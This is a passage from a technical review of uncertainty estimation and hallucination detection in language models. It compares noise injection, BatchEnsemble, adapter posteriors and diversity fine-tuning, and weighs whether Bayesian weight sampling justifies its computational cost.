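Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, make a more equal comparison because they use the same model for both methods. They draw ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, with and without random noise in the upper third of the network. To add the noise, they add a vector of small positive numbers to the activations of each chosen layer, which is approximately the same as shifting that layer's bias weights. They draw a new vector for each answer and keep it fixed throughout, so each answer comes from one altered model.

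Averaged over six models with 2 to 13 billion weights, noise raised the AUROC of the entropy of the ten final answers from 0.697 to 0.744 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.699 to 0.719 on CommonsenseQA, where the models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. On TriviaQA, the most open-ended of the three, AUROC rose only from 0.752 to 0.763. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772, but length-normalized predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, reached 0.793 without noise.

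Liu and colleagues also tested whether a higher sampling temperature could replace the noise. On GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no further gain, while adding noise at 0.8 did. This is decent evidence that noise inside the network adds something a higher temperature doesn't, but weaker evidence that the noise approximates a posterior. They chose the noise size that best detected errors on validation questions, and nothing in the method ties that size to what the training data left uncertain.

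Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt helped about as much as adding noise on factual questions. With Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.783 with shuffling, 0.785 with noise, and 0.792 with both. On GSM8K, shuffling had no effect and noise added six points.

Generating the same number of answers with weight sampling and output sampling doesn't fully equalize their computation. The noisy copies can run as one batch, which Liu and colleagues count as a single pass, but the processor still has to do each copy's work in the noisy layers. If the noise applies while the model reads the prompt, as sampling a whole model requires, a long prompt adds back much of the extra computation.

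### A memory-efficient ensemble

Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, reduced the memory that an ensemble needs with an older technique called BatchEnsemble. All members share one weight matrix U, and member i multiplies it entry by entry by the product of two vectors:

Wᵢ = U ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each member stores 8,192 numbers, an eighth of a rank-8 adapter. The vectors start near 1, so every member begins close to the pre-trained model. Arteaga and colleagues fine-tuned the shared matrix with one adapter, then merged the adapter into it. They built four members on Mistral-7B and trained small classifiers on the entropy and its aleatoric and epistemic parts to predict whether an answer was wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each method.

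| Method | Unanswerable questions | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Four adapters | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Four answers from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% |

The 97.8% is much less impressive than it looks. The test used only questions whose passage did not contain the answer. Arteaga and colleagues had trained the models to reply "I don't know" to such questions, and they counted every other reply as a hallucination. A program could find these hallucinations without estimating uncertainty, by checking whether the reply was "I don't know".

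On MMLU, the adapter ensemble had the best detector but the lowest accuracy, answering 44.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.7% for BatchEnsemble. The detectors were therefore tested on different sets of mistakes. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to combining the strong weight decay used by Wang and colleagues with adapters on every layer type. BatchEnsemble's detector was slightly worse than one built on four sampled answers.

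BatchEnsemble was faster than sampling, and its lead grew with the number of members. It runs all members in one batch, but the sampling baseline could probably do the same, so the speedup may be due more to the software than to the method. The paper did not test semantic entropy and suggests it for future work.

### What has been tested, and what is missing

Some visual question answering resembles free-form text generation but uses a fixed list of answers. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) trained image-and-text models with IVON to choose among 3,129 answers. For the same computation, their method was better than Monte Carlo dropout at deciding when to abstain. Subtracting the standard deviation across weight samples from the average probability improved it further, so disagreement between samples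 was useful in this setting. Unlike free-form text, however, a fixed list doesn't require grouping answers by meaning, and a single pass gives the probability of every answer.

The next table lists tests in which the model wrote its answers or the researchers scored whole written texts.

| Method | Task | Compared with | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble and Laplace-LoRA (Manchingal and colleagues) | CoQA, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, token entropy | Detection of errors |
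| Noise in activations (Liu and colleagues) | GSM8K, TriviaQA | Sampling without noise | Detection of errors |
| BatchEnsemble (Arteaga and colleagues) | Unanswerable questions | Four sampled answers, four adapters | Detection of replies other than "I don't know" |
| Low-rank weight noise (Zhang and colleagues) | Three sets of mathematics problems | Log-probability, answer length | Detection of errors |
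| Bayesian-LoRA (Lin and colleagues) | Competition mathematics | Temperature scaling, Laplace | NLL of written solutions, accuracy |
| IVON adapters (Cong and colleagues) | GSM8K, short programs | AdamW | Quality of the answers |
| IVON adapters (Daheim and colleagues) | Translation, summaries | AdamW | Quality of the outputs |
| Ensembles trained from scratch (Malinin and Gales) | Translation, speech | Log-probability | Detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs |
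| Monte Carlo dropout (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Translation | Log-probability | Detection of hallucinations |

BLoB, ScalaBL and Bayesian last layers are absent because the tests described earlier gave them listed options.

General benchmarks don't supply the missing comparison between weight sampling and output sampling. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets, from trivia to code and tool use. The families of methods it describes use a model's stated confidence, agreement among its answers, its token probabilities or its internal activations, and none compares several settings of the weights. The paper also found that collecting the evidence, for example by sampling more answers, often takes most of the computation, so comparing methods on accuracy alone is incomplete.

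The missing experiment would compare semantic entropy over many answers from one fine-tuned model with semantic entropy over answers from a posterior or an ensemble fitted to the same data, using equal computation for both. With a 2,000-token prompt, that could mean comparing 46 answers from one model with one answer from each of ten weight settings. The results should also separate errors where the model's answers vary from errors it repeats across samples. The AUROCs above combine both kinds, so a weight-sampling method could score well without catching any errors that output sampling misses.

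### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated errors are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) report a much higher share in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They drew ten answers for most prompts and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings. All the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% of the questions with a hallucinated answer on AmbigQA, the lowest share among seven datasets, and for 99% on a set of financial summaries.

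Part of the 99% comes from the grouping. Two summaries that differ only in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy over groups had an AUROC of 0.492 on those summaries, no better than guessing, while an entropy computed directly from the similarities reached 0.750. So the sampled summaries did differ, but the grouping discarded the difference. Weight sampling would have the same problem if it used the same groups.

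Token probabilities can detect some of the rest. Pawar and colleagues combined the entropy of each token with how much confidence varied across the sampled answers. When all the answers to a question fell into one group, this score was usually higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. Half of the correct answers do too, by definition, so at 56% the score is no help. The datasets had between 30 and 200 questions, and no method was best on all of them.

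Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong on some datasets. They propose a score based on the logits of the chosen tokens. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a token with logit 20 against a rival at 10 gets the same probability as one with logit 12 against a rival at 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the larger logit indicates that the model was trained on more relevant data, and they treat a high average logit as a sign of reliability.

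On questions where all the answers had the same meaning, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. The logit score reached 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets, which is a real but weak signal. Ma and colleagues compared the score only with semantic entropy, so it isn't clear that the raw logits improve on the ordinary probability of the answer. Training doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the loss unchanged.

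### Training a model to vary its answers

Another response to repeated errors is to change the model so that it repeats itself less. If fine-tuning lowered the probability of a wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.7, ten samples would all give that answer only 3% of the time instead of 60%. This would help only if right answers stayed more stable than wrong ones.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with adapters. The first trains the model on several paraphrases of the right answer to each question. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to prefer a list of varied paraphrases over a list of near-copies. Both sets of training answers vary only in wording. The table shows their results averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using semantic entropy as the detector.

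| Training | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, SQuAD | AUROC, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.683 | 64.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.708 | 55.2% |
| Varied paraphrases | 0.794 | 0.736 | 0.717 | 58.5% |
| DPO | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 65.8% |
| Varied paraphrases, then DPO | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 58.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the total improvement in AUROC. The two-stage method detects errors best, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by about six points. DPO by itself maintained accuracy and improved AUROC nearly as much on two of the three datasets, so it looks like the better tradeoff.

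Training on varied paraphrases affected wrong answers more than right ones. At a threshold that passes 80% of the correct answers, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on Natural Questions and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models also did better than higher sampling temperatures and other decoding methods that increase variety.

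It is less clear why paraphrases should have this effect. The training teaches nothing about which facts the model lacks, but it may flatten the model's predictions in general, and wrong answers may tend to start with smaller margins. If so, the model would still make large-margin errors after the training. Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's entropy also predicts errors in the original model's answers. A system could therefore answer with the original model and use the fine-tuned one only to detect errors, though it would have to run both.

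## Whether Bayesian methods are worth their cost at the largest scale

A company that serves a general assistant to millions of people would pay for weight sampling on every question, including the many that the model answers correctly. The expense makes sense only if four things are true:

1. Some costly errors come from uncertainty about the weights.
2. An affordable approximation captures that uncertainty.
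3. The result beats cheap corrections such as temperature scaling and output sampling.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost of the extra computation.

The best-known argument for Bayesian methods at large scale is *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers. They name scalability as the main obstacle and expect better algorithms to remove it. Sommer and Rügamer go further, claiming that drawing weight samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo now takes about as long as ordinary training. Rügamer is an author of both papers, so the papers aren't independent.

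### Errors that come from the weights

Papamarkou and colleagues open with an example from January 2024, in which they gave two chatbots the formula of sulfuric acid in text notation and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat said yes with 100% confidence, and Llama 2 70B said yes with 90%. The example shows that the models were overconfident, but not that uncertainty about their weights was the cause. If ten equally good versions of Llama 2 had all said yes with 90% confidence, a Bayesian average of them would have done the same.

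Sceptics reply that large models see too much data for much weight uncertainty to remain. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, quote the slogan "what do we need Bayes for?" and test it. They trained image classifiers on growing portions of a dataset and estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and Markov chains, among other methods. The average mutual information on test images generally followed a power law in the number of training examples N:

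mutual information ∝ N^γ

In simple models whose weights the data can determine, the exponent γ is −1, so a hundred times more data reduces epistemic uncertainty to 1% of its original value. An exponent of −0.5 would leave 10%, and one of −0.1 would leave 63%. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets typically don't make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

The experiments were run in settings quite different from large language models. In the CIFAR-10 dropout experiments, the largest training set was only four times the smallest. The trend also depended on the training method. With sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss, mutual information rose as the data grew. Larger vision transformers had less mutual information, while larger convolutional networks had more with IVON and about the same with dropout. Some of the measured mutual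 information must therefore reflect the training method rather than missing knowledge.

A better argument for Bayesian methods is that even a huge corpus may mention a fact only once, such as the year a small bridge opened, and more text about other subjects barely helps the model learn it. But a posterior over only the adapter weights doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it treats the pre-trained weights as fixed.

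Scale helps with overconfidence. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note that calibration has improved along with benchmark scores in leading models, but they deny that scale alone will make models reliable. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis in favor of Bayesian methods, Miani (2026) also accepts that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration but do not eliminate it.

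### The dispute over "epistemic"

Researchers also disagree about how to define the uncertainty these methods should capture. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list conflicting definitions and illustrate the conflict with a yes-or-no question. In their example, a learner has narrowed the probability of "yes" to either 0 or 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum, because the two remaining models contradict each other completely. But it is close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models, because only two are left.

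A learner that considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy of its possible models is 0.72 bits, so its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Mutual information therefore ranks this learner as less ignorant than the other, although this learner considers more models plausible.

Both numbers are useful, for different purposes. A single "yes" or "no" would tell the learner with two models left which one is right, but the other learner would still be mostly ignorant. So mutual information is a sensible way to choose the next example to label, even if it is a poor measure of how much remains to be learned.

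A third definition is based on how close the question is to the training data. Under it, the answer for either learner depends on what else that learner was trained on.

The word "irreducible" causes a similar problem. Some researchers call all the error of the best model in a chosen class aleatoric, since more data can't remove it, while others count only the noise that no model could predict. If a language model's frozen weights contain a mistake that no adapter can correct, the first group would call the resulting error aleatoric, and the second would call it epistemic because a better base model would fix it. A company choosing between buying more fine-tuning data and switching base models needs to know which definition an uncertainty score uses.

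Kirchhof and colleagues find the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" useful in training, particularly for choosing data, provided that authors define them. They object mainly to applying the distinction to chatbots, because users can add information at any point. Uncertainty that looks irreducible can then be reduced by asking the user a question.

### Whether an affordable approximation captures it

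Sommer and Rügamer's main evidence is a table comparing samplers with ensembles and ordinary optimization, using results from other papers. The selection below gives the table's log-likelihood scores as NLL.

| Model and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 11.2 million | NLL | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette images | 22 million | NLL | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
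| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | NLL | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, detecting unfamiliar inputs | 218 million | AUROC | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, English text | 218 million | Loss | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

The image results clearly favor sampling. The only language model in the table is Llama 3, where Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of 8 billion weights, the size of one of the model's 32 layers and many times the size of a rank-8 adapter. Sampling was much better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but made the model worse at predicting English. If the loss is an average per token in natural logarithms, the sampled model gave the right token about 18% less probability. Sommer and Rügamer describe the table as showing parity or better throughout, but the last row contradicts this.

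They don't claim to have sampled a whole large language model. They recommend that researchers focus on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, a range that includes adapters, and keep the rest of the language model fixed.

There is some direct evidence that adapter posteriors don't measure what they should. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, on different amounts of data from a paraphrase dataset and from ARC, and applied Laplace-LoRA to it. The estimated uncertainty was supposed to reflect the data, but it stayed flat however much they used. They suggest that pre-training on so much text leaves little for a comparatively tiny fine-tuning set to change. Another possibility is that the prior set the width of the posterior, as happens when a model is already nearly certain about its training questions.

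Papamarkou and colleagues point to a deeper flaw in Gaussian approximations, which is that they depend on how the model is parameterized. In an adapter where A and B are single numbers, A = 1 and B = 1 give the same model as A = 10 and B = 0.1, since only the product matters. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both numbers, the product has a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the first case and about 1 in the second, so identical models get uncertainties that differ by a factor of about seven.

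Miani writes more bluntly that, at scale, the field "over-promises but under-delivers". Computationally demanding posteriors are too slow, and very simple ones have little or no advantage over a single model. As a compromise, the thesis proposes finding the weight changes that would alter the model's predictions on the training data, forbidding them, and giving every other direction in weight space a variance of 1.

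For example, let a logit be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and suppose x₂ was 0 in every training example. The method keeps θ₁ fixed and samples θ₂ with a standard deviation of 1. All the samples agree on a new input with x₂ = 0, but on one with x₂ = 3 their logits have a standard deviation of 3. In a large adapter, nearly every direction in parameter space is unconstrained by the training data, as θ₂ is here. A thousand four-option questions can constrain at most 3,000 of 6 million directions, because each question fixes at most three differences between logits.

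Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs with this posterior on large models. However, the posterior fixes a direction just as firmly after one training example as after a thousand, so it can be used to detect questions unlike anything in the training data but not to distinguish between little and ample evidence. Miani acknowledges that the assumptions that make the posterior exact are "arguably extreme".

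### Whether it beats cheap corrections

Sommer and Rügamer's table does not include temperature scaling or output sampling as baselines, though these are the comparisons that matter most to someone who already has a working model. On multiple-choice questions, a single fitted temperature has been hard to beat.

A result from Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, further weakens the case for weight sampling. Across image-classification methods that included deep ensembles, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two kinds of estimate were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human annotators disagreed.

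If the two scores rank questions almost identically, a system that abstains on the most uncertain 10% will skip nearly the same questions with either. A single model's entropy approximates the aleatoric score in one pass. This argument is weaker for language models, because Malinin and Gales found that disagreement between models could detect untranslated French when total uncertainty could not, although their models were trained from separate random initializations.

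For Sommer and Rügamer, whether Bayesian methods justify their computation in language models depends on the task. In open-ended writing, many next words are acceptable, so a model can be uncertain about the wording but quite sure of the content. They concede that the benefits for such writing are "still unclear", although averaging over weights can improve perplexity.

They see a stronger case for Bayesian methods where a language model acts as a classifier, for example when it sorts requests by urgency, supports a diagnosis or picks which documents to pass to another model. The answers then come from a fixed list, the posterior predictive is easy to compute, and a wrong choice has definite consequences. They also expect gains when a model must produce text in a strict format, such as a command for another program, but they offer no experiment on this.

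### What the computation costs

Papamarkou and colleagues, who favor Bayesian methods, argue that estimating uncertainty should take no more computation than making an ordinary prediction, because otherwise it might be wiser to use the computation for a better model. Methods that average ten full passes don't meet this standard. A Bayesian last layer nearly does, but it can't represent uncertainty about the features it receives.

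In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, running a larger model was a better use of computation on OpenBookQA than drawing ten samples from a smaller one. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model with an ordinary adapter had about the same NLL as ten BLoB samples from the 4-billion-weight model, and it was more accurate. Its single pass takes about 3.5 times as much computation as one pass through the smaller model, while the ten samples take ten passes. A developer already using the largest model they can run doesn't have that option, but they could let the model write a longer solution or check its own answer.

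Storage is a weaker objection. Sommer and Rügamer quote the criticism that nobody will ever store several copies of a model like GPT-5, and they reply that any organization able to train one can also store the copies. They are right about disk storage, since a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a hundred copies take up 200. Keeping the copies in GPU memory and running them is more expensive. With 80 gigabytes per GPU, the weights of one copy fill 25 GPUs, and those of ten copies fill 250.

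Sommer and Rügamer agree that prediction is the bottleneck. They estimate that current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a single network, even after parallelization. They propose compressing a large set of samples into a small one that keeps the most informative samples. That could cut a thousand passes to ten, but ten is still a lot of computation for a public assistant.

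Another way to avoid storing several sets of weights is to put the randomness in the network's activations. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, replaced part of each transformer layer with units that draw random values from a learned distribution. With a training set of about 2,000 stories and prompts, this lowered perplexity from 255 to 198 and ECE from 0.060 to 0.044. Prediction still requires averaging several passes, however, and models with a perplexity near 200 are far too weak to support conclusions about large ones.

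Whether the extra computation is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each answer costs a cent to generate, so nine extra passes on each of 1,000 questions cost $90. Suppose also that sampling flags 21 answers that cheaper methods would have let through, that one of them is wrong, and that checking each takes $2 worth of a person's time. The system then spends $132 to catch one additional error, which is worth it for a missed drug interaction but not for a wrong film date. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured well how often sampling catches additional errors.

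### Closed weights and reinforcement learning

Customers of a model with hidden weights would need its developer to do the sampling and sell them the resulting score. The developer would pay for the computation, while the user would get most of the benefit of catching an error.

Serving many sampled versions of a model is easier with adapters than with full copies. Processors work most efficiently when they handle many requests at once, and requests that use different adapters can be handled together because they share the frozen weights. With full copies, requests to one version can't fill idle time on the processors that hold another.

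Bayesian methods face a more theoretical difficulty with reinforcement learning, which developers usually use to finish training a model. The model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for fixed data, but here the model writes its own data, and the rewards are scores rather than observations with probabilities.

Statisticians have a substitute called a Gibbs posterior, which puts a reward where the log-likelihood would be:

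p(θ | R) ∝ p(θ) exp( ηR(θ) )

R(θ) is the average reward of the weights θ, and η sets how much the reward counts. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible before the reward is counted, and they earn average rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. With η = 10, the better one gets a probability of 0.73. With η = 100, it gets 0.99995, which leaves almost no uncertainty. Nothing in the training run fixes η, so the developer effectively chooses how uncertain the model will be. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues cite statistical work on calibrating posteriors of this kind, but their own ensemble loss needs the probability of a known right answer, and most reinforcement learning doesn't supply such an answer.

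Bayesian methods are easier to apply to the reward model than to the assistant trained with it, because the reward model assigns a probability to each choice people make between two answers, which gives an ordinary likelihood. This is one reason work on ensembles of reward models is further along than work on posteriors over assistants.

A posterior fitted before reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either, because that training changes the model, and the posterior's center and width no longer match it.

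### Where the case is stronger

Papamarkou and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods most strongly where data are scarce, as they are when fine-tuning on a small specialized dataset. Suppose a hospital has 600 labeled cases, can run the model on its own computers, needs answers only from a short list, and has a doctor who can review the uncertain ones. Most of the objections above are then much weaker. The hospital still has to compare the method with temperature scaling, but it may have too few cases to set many aside for fitting a temperature. A prior can also add medical knowledge missing from the cases, if someone can express that knowledge as a distribution over weights, which Papamarkou and colleagues admit is hard.

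Bayesian methods can also be worth their cost for choosing which data to label, because the extra passes can save human labor. If scoring 1,000 unlabeled questions with ten samples takes 10,000 passes at a cent each, the round costs $100. That cost is recovered if the better choice saves two hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour. The sampled models are not served to users, so there is no serving cost either. Papamarkou and colleagues urge the field to test its methods on sequential decisions like this, since standard accuracy benchmarks favor ordinary training.

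The case for Bayesian methods is weakest for general assistants, partly because many of their uncertainties are not about the weights. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an estimate that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, are ambiguous. Their example is the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which depends on the country. If the user might mean either of two countries, every good version of the model should split its probability between the two dates in the same way. The mutual information between the answer and the weights is then zero, and the model should ask which country the user means.

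Nguyen-Hien and colleagues generalize from cases like this by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce. They measure it by the mutual information between the answer and the experiment's result, such as the user's reply or a document the system retrieves. In the film example, asking the user would provide one bit of information, while more training data would provide none. On this view, sampling the weights is one experiment among several, and Hou and colleagues were wrong to call ambiguity aleatoric, because their own method suggests asking the user to resolve it.

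The rule is attractive because it connects each kind of uncertainty to an action, but it also makes weight sampling harder to justify in an assistant that can search the web. If the model is unsure when a small bridge opened, a search will usually settle the date with less computation than running ten versions of the model to detect the doubt. Weight sampling could still help by showing that a search is needed when the model seems sure, but a system could instead search for every date.
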